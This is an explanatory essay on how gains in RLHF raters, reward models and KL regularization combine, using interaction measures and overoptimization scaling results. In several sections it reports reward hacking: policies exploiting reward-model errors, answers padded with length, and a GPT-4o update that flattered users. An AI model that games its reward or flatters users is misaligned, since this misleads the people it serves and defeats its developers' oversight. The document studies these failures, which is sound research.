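# Do better raters, elicitation, reward models and regularization in AI alignment substitute for or complement each other?

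## What are the layers of an alignment pipeline, and what would it mean for them to substitute or complement?

Developers first train a language model on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) to predict what comes next. After this stage, the model may respond to a question by adding more questions like it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, fixes much of this. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey, points out that it does not guarantee helpful, honest or safe answers. Developers therefore usually add a stage that trains the model on judgments of its outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

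That stage has four steps, here called layers. Raters, who may be people or AI models, judge outputs. An elicitation protocol sets the form of their judgments. A reward model, usually a language model with a different last layer of weights, learns from the judgments to give any output a numerical score. Optimization then changes the model being trained, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher.

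Researchers have proposed improvements to every layer: better raters, more detailed questions, larger reward models, and tighter limits on the optimizer. A laboratory with a limited budget needs to know how the gains combine. Two improvements are substitutes if they fix the same errors, in which case paying for both wastes some of the money. They are complements if one does little until the other is in place, which makes it wasteful to pay for that one alone.

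### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread did not rise, and a rater reads two answers from the model. One is short, suggests that the yeast was dead, and explains how to test yeast in warm water. The other confidently lists twelve causes, one of which is false (it recommends extra salt to feed the yeast).

In the most common protocol, the rater picks the better answer. Other protocols ask for separate scores on accuracy and clarity, or have two models debate the answers in front of the rater. A developer can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. During training, a model called the verifier then checks whether each output meets each criterion. In this example, the rater uses the first protocol and picks the yeast answer.

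The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) states it in the standard form:

P(yeast answer preferred) = σ(r(yeast) − r(list))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training looks for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable. In practice that means minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the yeast answer 2 points ahead, this pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if it puts the list 2 points ahead, the pair adds 2.13. Only gaps between scores count, so the scale has no natural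 zero.

Rating errors carry over into the rewards fitted with this formula. If careful raters would pick the yeast answer 90% of the time, the reward gap that fits their choices is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If half the raters click at random, the share falls to 70% and the fitted gap to about 0.85. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it gives the optimizer a weaker signal.

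Policy training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt and y the output. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, in units called nats. For a single output, the measure is the natural log of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's. If the starting model gave the yeast answer a probability of 0.05 and the policy gives it 0.20, the log-ratio is ln 4, about 1.39. The penalty then subtracts 0.14 from the objective for that output if β is 0.1, and 1.39 if β is 1. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that the starting model already encodes prior knowledge and safe behavior, so the size of any preference-driven update needs a limit.

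The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model assigns equal probability to both bread answers and β = 1, the careful raters' gap of 2.2 gives the yeast answer odds of 9 to 1, and the half-random raters' gap of 0.85 gives it odds of 7 to 3.

No developer can compute that solution over all possible texts, so practice relies on approximations.

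PPO, or proximal policy optimization, works in a loop. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, while limiting how far each update can go. This takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models loaded at once (the policy, the starting model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the expected score).

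DPO, or direct preference optimization, has no separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution and uses β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's in place of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, derives the DPO loss by substituting that quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then requires only a fixed set of preference pairs. DPO merges the reward-model and regularization layers, so a better reward model can help it only indirectly, for instance by relabeling the pairs.

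In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. A larger n means stronger optimization.

All three methods raise a proxy reward, the score that training optimizes in place of what the developers wanted. The gold reward is a better measure of what they wanted. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a case in a deployed model. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. The update used a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards during training. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though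 expert testers had said that it "felt off". Lambert guesses that this happened because reinforcement learning optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve.

### Measuring whether two improvements overlap

Let Y be some measure of how good the final model is, with higher numbers better. Write Y(0) for the pipeline with neither improvement, Y(A) and Y(B) for the pipeline with one of them, and Y(AB) for the pipeline with both. The interaction is the gain from both together minus the two separate gains, which simplifies to:

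Interaction = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0)

Two improvements are complements if their interaction is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to study joint causes of disease, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

Suppose two filters, such as two checks on the raters' work, each independently catch half of all errors. The pipeline catches no errors with neither filter, 50% with either one, and 75% with both, because the second filter catches half of the errors that the first misses. The interaction is 0.75 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0 = −0.25, so the filters are substitutes. The interaction would be −0.50 if both filters caught exactly the same errors, and zero if they caught entirely different halves.

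If two steps in series, such as a rater's judgment and the reward model's compression of it, each preserve the signal with probability 0.8, both preserve it with probability 0.64. Raising either step to 0.9 gives 0.72, and raising both gives 0.81. The interaction is 0.81 − 0.72 − 0.72 + 0.64 = +0.01. The steps are complements because a better first step gives the second more signal to preserve.

Economic theory generalizes this test with the concept of "increasing differences", which a function has if the gain from raising one input never shrinks as the other input rises. For smooth functions of two inputs, this means that the cross-derivative ∂²Y/∂a∂b is never negative (Yildiz 2024, lecture on *Supermodularity*). Two steps in series have the form Y = ab, whose cross-derivative is +1, and two independent filters have the form Y = a + b − ab, whose cross-derivative is −1. Multiplying these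 by the sizes of the two improvements gives the figures above, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the steps and −(0.5 × 0.5) = −0.25 for the filters. A small interaction may therefore reflect small improvements, and is weak evidence by itself of how tightly two layers depend on each other.

Estimating an interaction takes four measurements. Clinical researchers get them from a factorial trial, in which some patients receive treatment A, some B, some both and some neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for that design. A study that compares only the old pipeline with the fully upgraded one measures the total gain but not the interaction. A study that adds improvements one after another can't estimate the interaction either, because it never tests the later ones alone.

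Even with all four cells, the estimate of the interaction is noisy because it combines the errors of four measurements. An experimenter would need roughly 30,000 independent outputs in each cell for the +0.01 in the series example to be two standard errors from zero. Many real interactions between layers are probably too small for an ordinary experiment to detect, so a result of "no significant interaction" is weak evidence that two improvements simply add.

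### Making up for a weak layer

People who ask whether a large reward model can substitute for good raters often mean whether more of one can compensate for less of the other. That depends on how much more of one input would keep the result the same if the other fell. The interaction instead measures whether more of one input lowers or raises what an extra unit of the other contributes. *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (Stern, 2008) traces how economists conflated these two ideas over some seventy years. Calling the first an "offset" leaves "substitute" free to mean a negative interaction.

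Two inputs can be complements even when more of one makes up for less of the other. Suppose output is x times y. Then 2 × 8 and 4 × 4 both give 16, so a larger y can make up for a smaller x. But each input also raises the value of the other, since an extra unit of x adds 8 when y is 8 and only 4 when y is 4. Stern notes that, in the ordinary case of two inputs, theory leads one to expect that inputs that can replace each other at constant output will usually also raise each other's marginal product. Showing that a bigger reward model made up for poor raters therefore doesn't show that better raters would have been worth less with the bigger model.

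The bread example contains an offset of this kind. Half-random raters cut the odds for the yeast answer from 9 to 1 down to 7 to 3. A developer could restore the original odds for this pair by lowering β from 1 to about 0.39, so that the optimizer acts more strongly on the weaker signal. But lowering β also gives every mistaken difference in the reward model's scores more influence.

There is also a limit to how much an improvement in one layer can offset a decline in another. In the series example, a pipeline whose two steps preserve the signal with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9 preserves it overall with probability 0.72. If the first step's probability falls to 0.75, raising the second's to 0.96 makes up for it. If the first falls below 0.72, no improvement to the second can bring the overall probability back to 0.72, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

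In the extreme case of perfect complements, output is the smaller of the two inputs, min(x, y), so more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If y is 2, output is 2 whether x is 2 or 200. Stern describes the line of constant output in this case as a right angle. The interaction depends on the starting point. From x = 4 and y = 4, one more unit of either input alone adds nothing and one more of both adds 1, so the interaction is +1. From x = 2 and y = 8, an extra unit of x adds 1 with or without an extra unit of y, so the interaction is zero. In a pipeline with one badly lagging layer, an experiment on that layer and a healthy one could therefore show no interaction, even though the lagging layer limits what the healthy one can contribute.

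### The sign depends on the scale

The series example showed complements and the filter example showed substitutes, but both interactions disappear on a logarithmic scale, which is a reasonable way to measure either outcome. Logarithms turn products into sums. In the series example, 0.64 × 0.81 equals 0.72 × 0.72, so the two improvements add on that scale. The same is true of the filters when the outcome is the logarithm of the share of errors that get through, because 1 × 0.25 equals 0.5 × 0.5.

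VanderWeele and Knol give a real case in which the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. The risk of lung cancer was 0.0011 for people with no exposure to smoking or asbestos, 0.0095 for those who only smoked, 0.0067 for those exposed only to asbestos, and 0.0450 for those exposed to both. The interaction formula gives +0.0299. On the ratio scale, however, the interaction is negative, because the risk ratio for both exposures is only 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios. They add that whenever both factors have some effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. Saying only that two things "interact" is therefore not very informative.

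Alignment research is especially exposed to this problem because it often reports win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. Suppose improvements A and B each beat the unimproved model 70% of the time, and the two together beat it 87% of the time. The unimproved model wins 50% against itself, so the interaction in win rates is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.50 = −0.03, and A and B look like substitutes. The same results can be converted with the Bradley-Terry formula to Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that many public leaderboards use. The separate gains are then about 147 points each and the joint gain is about 330, so the interaction is about +36 and A and B look like complements.

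The problem is worse if a measure only shows which model is better and not by how much. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, proved that any ranking in which more is always strictly better can be represented by numbers with increasing differences. With four cells, raising the top number enough makes the interaction positive, while lowering the bottom number enough makes it negative, and neither change affects the order. Chambers and Echenique do not conclude that the concept is useless, and it does have content where the units themselves mean something, as with a surplus that people can measure and divide.

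Absolute differences in an outcome that matters seem the best measure for allocating resources. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. Both rates rise by a factor of 2.5, so the groups look alike on the ratio scale. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. A laboratory deciding where to put its next month of work faces much the same choice, if it can count something like serious errors per thousand answers.

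Some interactions survive a change of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on how genes and environments combine, gives the example of a factor that raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. Stretching the scale cannot turn a rise into a fall. The paper also warns that the result is not robust to outliers, which is probably also true of benchmark averages in which a few prompts have extreme scores. A reversal is still much firmer evidence than an interaction whose sign holds only when outcomes are measured in percentage points, and reversals seem most likely in the optimization layer.

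### What counts as better optimization

Improvement has a fairly clear meaning for three of the layers. Raters can be more accurate, protocols can draw out more information, and reward models can predict judgments better. "Improving optimization", however, has two opposite meanings. It can mean optimizing harder, with a lower β, more training steps or a larger n, so that the policy reaches a higher proxy reward, or restraining the optimizer more, so that the policy stays where the reward model is reliable. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main way to control overoptimization in practice, and a developer who raises it deliberately accepts a lower proxy reward.

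The choice between these meanings can reverse the sign of the interaction with reward-model quality. The gold rewards below are invented, but they follow the usual account, in which a better reward model allows more optimization before the gold reward falls.

| | Weak reward model | Strong reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Light optimization | 6 | 7 |
| Hard optimization | 4 | 9 |

If we start with light optimization and a weak reward model, and treat harder optimization as the improvement, the interaction is 9 − 7 − 4 + 6 = +4, so the better reward model and harder optimization are complements. If we instead start with hard optimization and treat lighter optimization as the improvement, the interaction is 7 − 9 − 6 + 4 = −4, so the two improvements are substitutes. Both calculations use the same four numbers correctly. No change of scale would remove the interaction, because harder optimization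 lowers the gold reward under the weak reward model and raises it under the strong one.

Careful developers would retune the strength of optimization for each reward model, which here means light optimization for the weak one and hard for the strong one. Whether retuning and the better reward model complement or substitute for each other still depends on the untuned setting. If it was light, their interaction is 9 − 7 − 6 + 6 = +2, so they are complements. If it was hard, the interaction is 9 − 9 − 6 + 4 = −2, so they are substitutes, because the hard setting is already right for the better reward model and retuning adds nothing.

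## How does the quality of the reward model change what further optimization yields?

The idea that a better reward model allows more optimization before the gold reward falls comes largely from one set of experiments at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes, optimized against each, and tracked the gold reward as optimization proceeded.

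Doing this with people would have been very expensive, since every point on a curve needs fresh judgments of many outputs. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. They optimized it with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n for n up to 60,000. On the gold scale, zero is the average score of the starting policy's outputs and one unit is a standard deviation.

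One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, and its gold score was 0.48. The highest of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The highest of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so "gold" here means only the standard that the proxies had to match.

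### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence directly as ln n − (n − 1)/n. That comes to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 (d ≈ 2.4) and 10 nats at n = 60,000 (d ≈ 3.2). The curves that fit best were:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

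Here α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends back down. This β is not the KL-penalty coefficient. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still predicted the results well. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

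For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is α − 2βd. The gold reward therefore peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls back to zero at d = α/β. (A chart caption in the paper mislabels α/2β, the location of the peak, as the maximum score.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. The curve peaks where the slope reaches zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the height of the peak is β times that distance. The peak is therefore very sensitive to β. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20 and raises it from 1.4 to 5.0. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization.

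For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, while β fell as the reward model grew. On this fit, a larger reward model helps reinforcement learning only by making the curve bend down less.

Two kinds of error could produce these coefficients. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with high proxy scores would partly select for noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. For example, if the noise variance were a quarter of the gold score's variance, the gold score would rise by 80% of each gain in the proxy score. A fall requires something else, such as errors that grow as outputs become less like the reward model's training data. For example,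 longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to independent noise and most of β to failures far from the training data.

### The interaction between quality and pressure

Take best-of-n with α = 1, and suppose that a better reward model halves β from 0.1 to 0.05. These numbers are illustrative.

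| Gold reward | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 8 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse reward model (β = 0.1) | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Better reward model (β = 0.05) | 0.95 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Gain from the better model | 0.05 | 1.25 | 3.20 | 5.00 |

The worse model peaks at 2.5, at d = 5, and the better one at 5, at d = 10. Switching to the better model adds only 0.05 at d = 1 but 3.20 at d = 8. The interaction is therefore 3.20 − 0.05 = +3.15, so reward-model quality and optimization pressure are complements. A laboratory that optimizes very lightly would waste most of the money it spent on a better reward model.

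If we instead start at d = 8 with the worse model and treat restraint as the improvement, pulling back to d = 5 gains 0.9 with that model but loses 1.05 with the better one. The interaction is −1.05 − 0.9 = −1.95, so quality and restraint are substitutes. This holds on any scale because the effect of restraint changes sign, as in the earlier invented table.

The distances in the table are much longer than any in the experiment. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. But the pattern does not depend on the scale of the distances. Dividing every d by three and multiplying every β by three moves the peaks to about 1.7 and 3.3, close to the range that Gao and colleagues measured. It also divides every reward by three, which leaves the signs unchanged.

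The result depends on what "better" means. Raising α or lowering β increases the slope of the curve at every distance, so either change complements optimization pressure. But a reward model that is more accurate on ordinary outputs and more fragile on unusual ones could have both a higher α and a higher β. If α rises by 0.2 and β by 0.05, the slope changes by 0.2 − 0.1d, which is negative beyond d = 2. Past that point the new model and further optimization would be substitutes, even though the new model would score clearly better on a test of ordinary outputs.

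### Must the gold reward rise and then fall?

Errors in a reward model do not always cause the true reward to peak and then fall as optimization continues. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so choosing the best of more samples can never systematically lower the true reward. Errors matter when they raise the scores of the outputs that optimization selects relative to the others.

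Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result for best-of-n and similar methods. Under fairly mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The four possible shapes are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, steady decline, and a fall followed by a rise. Restraint helps with the second and third shapes, doesn't help with the first, and may do harm with the fourth, because a cautious developer might stop near the bottom. So the claim that reward model quality substitutes for restraint depends on the worse model's curve turning down within the range of n a developer would use.

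*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites an earlier worst-case result. If ε is the typical size of the reward model's errors, best-of-n can fall short of a good policy by an amount on the order of ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the bound is a product, reducing ε lowers it more when n is large, so the two are again complements. But the loss in OpenAI's curves grows much more slowly with n. The loss term in the best-of-n formula is βd², and d² is about ln n − 1. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies √n by 10 but d² by only about 2.3, so the errors of those proxies were apparently far from the worst case.

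The rise and fall has reappeared in other settings. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same type of curve to a relative of DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward and replacing d with the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. The fit is fairly weak support for the exact formula, since a curve with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped patterns.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing the interaction. In its best-of-n experiment, optimizing against a standard Bradley-Terry reward model led to reward hacking as the KL divergence grew, while a reward model designed to resist hacking stayed aligned with the gold reward. The paper proposes the hacking-resistant model, so independent replication would be valuable.

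### Larger reward models in real training runs

*Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training a family of reasoning models, compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, far larger than OpenAI's proxies, by training one policy with each in turn. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Training against the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

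The developers also tried several ways to stabilize training. Every run they tabulated with the 7-billion-parameter reward model had a small KL penalty. When they also averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, and compressed extreme rewards, stable training lasted 950 steps instead of 350 and the ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, a run with all these techniques scored 90.0, compared with 91.0 for a run with none of them.

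A better reward model seems to substitute for regularization here, and the developers recommend using the techniques only when training becomes unstable. But the two comparisons used different policies, and the second policy already scored around 90 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. Every run in the first comparison also included the KL penalty, so the results don't isolate its effect. They fit the prediction from the curves but don't measure how reward model quality and regularization interact.

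*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a newer version of the gold-model experiment on creative writing. Its reward models, called judges, are language models that read two stories and write which is better. The judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the gold model has 32 billion. The policies have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learn by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

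Larger judges produced better policies when the policy had 4 billion parameters and the judges gave only a verdict. The average gold rating of the five best checkpoints was 1467 Elo with a 4-billion judge, 1513 with an 8-billion judge and 1630 with a 14-billion judge, so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reason before answering, where the rating was 1488 with the 8-billion judge and 1437 with the 14-billion judge. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of 50 points may be mostly luck.

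Overoptimization also appeared under one reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

### Size against data

A developer can improve a reward model by making it larger or by collecting more comparisons. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues trained reward models at every combination of size and number of comparisons. Estimating how the two interact requires this design, which is rare in this literature.

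Below about 2,000 comparisons, no reward model did much better than chance (a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693), whatever its size. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, every model improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster.

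Model size and data are therefore complements above the threshold, because each extra comparison helps a larger model more. Below it, adding parameters achieves almost nothing because there is too little data.

Comparison data and reward model size may still be able to make up for each other. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If this is true, a developer short of comparisons could use a larger model to reach the same loss and then optimize just as hard. This would be an offset in the sense used earlier, which is compatible with a positive interaction. It would also mean that developers could decide how hard to optimize from validation loss alone, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

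How α and β depend on the amount of data was less clear than how they depend on size, and the 2022 paper gives no formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Possible answers have rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of these are relevant to any particular prompt. The best of 2pM random draws is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average, so no policy can gain much more than that from the data. A second argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a policy that may move only K nats from its starting point. Both limits apply, which gives:

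gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The minimum makes data and KL budget something like the perfect complements described earlier. Let σ and p both be 1. With 1,000 comparisons and a budget of 7.6 nats, the two limits coincide at a gain of 3.90. Collecting ten times as much data alone, or raising the budget to 9.9 nats alone, leaves the limit at 3.90. Doing both raises it to 4.45, an interaction of +0.55.

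The formula also suggests that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the amount of preference data affects optimization, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%. The data could not distinguish between the √(log M) and log M fits, but both imply that returns to more data diminish quickly.

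Some parts of the law remain untested. The experiment varied the amount of data and chose the best n each time, so it did not measure the joint effect of data and KL budget. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons also meant adding prompts, and some of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts. Nobody trained a policy on these reward models.

The results also cast some doubt on the threshold of 2,000 comparisons. One smooth curve fits proxies trained on as few as 600, which would be surprising if training on fewer than 2,000 were useless. Gao and colleagues found that larger models do not cross the threshold much earlier, but they noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be an artifact. Reward models built on today's pretrained models may need fewer comparisons to become useful.

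Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy's outputs change and use them to retrain the reward model. If α and β stay constant and the policy covers its total distance d in k equal stages, with retraining between stages, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. This gain is proportional to β, which is lower for a better reward model, so retraining is a substitute for a better initial reward model. The gain also grows with d, so retraining complements optimization pressure.

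*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but improvement began to level off after three rounds. The formula also gives diminishing returns, adding 1.1βd from one stage to three and 0.7βd from three to six, but it assumes that the coefficients stay constant, which does not fit reward models that keep improving. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice in the simulation, but it made optimization somewhat less flexible.

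### Does a larger policy exploit the reward model more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Results were similar with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. A larger policy and optimization against a reward model were therefore substitutes in this experiment, since the larger policy could already do some of what the smaller one learned from optimization.

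Raychev and colleagues got a different result with reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. The larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. However, this comparison is in training steps, while the earlier one used KL divergence. A policy could peak at an earlier step just because it moves further with each step, though at OpenAI the larger policy moved less per step. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies kept reaching higher gold ratings.

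This study doesn't show whether a larger policy makes a larger judge more valuable, because it varied the size of each only with the other fixed at 4 billion parameters. An 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge beat the reverse arrangement by 1645 to 1513 with verdict-only judges, but lost by 1402 to 1488 with reasoning judges. Whether additional parameters should go to the policy or the judge therefore seems to depend on the kind of judge.

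### What a gold model leaves out

The labels in the OpenAI experiment contain no mistakes, because they always favor the answer that the gold model scores higher. Human raters, by contrast, get tired, misread answers and disagree. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they went back to deterministic labels.

The experiment's more serious omission is systematic bias in the raters. Real raters may favor answers that only look right, and a reward model that fits their judgments perfectly will reward those answers too. In the experiment, a proxy that matches its labels perfectly also matches the gold reward perfectly, so nothing in principle limits what a better reward model can achieve. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this source of overoptimization the main limitation of their work.

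The curves suggest how omitting rater bias might matter. Suppose α = 1 and β is the sum of two parts, 0.05 from the reward model's own errors and 0.05 from the raters' bias. The best-of-n peak is then 2.5. Halving either part raises it to 3.3, and halving both raises it to 5, so the interaction is about +0.83 and better raters complement a better reward model. This holds only if the developer optimizes up to the new peak after each improvement. At a fixed d, the gains from the two improvements add, with no interaction. The calculation also assumes that the two parts of β add, which an experiment with a gold model and no biased raters cannot test.

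The proxies and the gold model may also share mistakes, which would make the proxies look safer to optimize than they are. In the 2022 study, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and in the creative-writing study, the judges, policies and gold model all came from the Qwen3 family.

Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that did not use a gold model. The researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of the models, and scored it with both. A growing gap between the two scores reveals errors peculiar to the model used for optimization. But a bias shared by all the raters would be present in both halves, so both scores could rise while the answers got worse.

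## Can a KL penalty make up for an inaccurate reward model?

A developer who can't afford a better reward model can still raise the KL penalty. Raising it costs almost nothing and keeps the policy closer to the starting model, where the reward model is usually most reliable. The penalty would fully offset the inaccuracy if the resulting policy were as good as one trained with the better reward model.

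The exact solution given earlier reweights the starting model's outputs by e^(r/λ), where λ is the penalty coefficient. The earlier formula wrote this coefficient as β, which OpenAI's curves use for something else.

### What an error costs

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much a policy gains on one reward when it trains on another. Their Theorem 2 is:

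gain in r′ = Cov(r′, e^(r/λ) / average of e^(r/λ))

Training uses r, and r′ measures the result. The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's outputs. The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability, so the gold reward rises if training tends to make outputs with high gold reward more likely. Estimating the gain requires only samples from the starting model and their scores. In tests at Apple, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ required more.

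Suppose the starting model gives the two bread answers equal probability, and the gold reward is 1 for the yeast answer and 0 for the list. Training on the gold reward with λ = 1 raises the probability of the yeast answer from 50% to 73%. Training on a proxy that overrates the list by 0.5 raises it only to 62%, so the average gold reward is 0.11 lower than after training on the gold reward.

Proposition 3 gives this loss for any set of outputs:

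loss = Cov(r\*, w · (1 − e^(N/λ) / average of e^(N/λ)))

Here r\* is the gold reward, N is the proxy's error (proxy minus gold), and w is the factor by which training on the gold reward would multiply an output's probability. The formula averages over outputs of the policy trained on the gold reward. The error appears only inside an exponential, as N/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the error's impact grows exponentially as the penalty falls. They offer this as an explanation of the overoptimization seen at OpenAI.

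That conclusion needs a condition, as the bread example shows.

| Gold reward lost | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy overrates the list by 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Proxy overrates the list by 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

An error of 0.5 leaves the yeast answer ahead, so a policy that optimizes hard enough still chooses it. An error of 1.5 puts the list ahead, and with a weak penalty the policy then chooses the list almost every time. A strong penalty greatly limits the damage, but even at λ = 1 the policy gives the yeast answer only 38% of the time, down from 50% before training.

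Proposition 4 puts an upper limit on the loss:

loss ≤ (W/λ) × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

If all rewards lie between −B and B, the proof allows W = e^(2B/λ). If B is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the typical error is 0.1, the limit is 0.37 at λ = 1 and 5.5 at λ = 0.5. The loss cannot exceed 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the limit is already useless at λ = 0.5.

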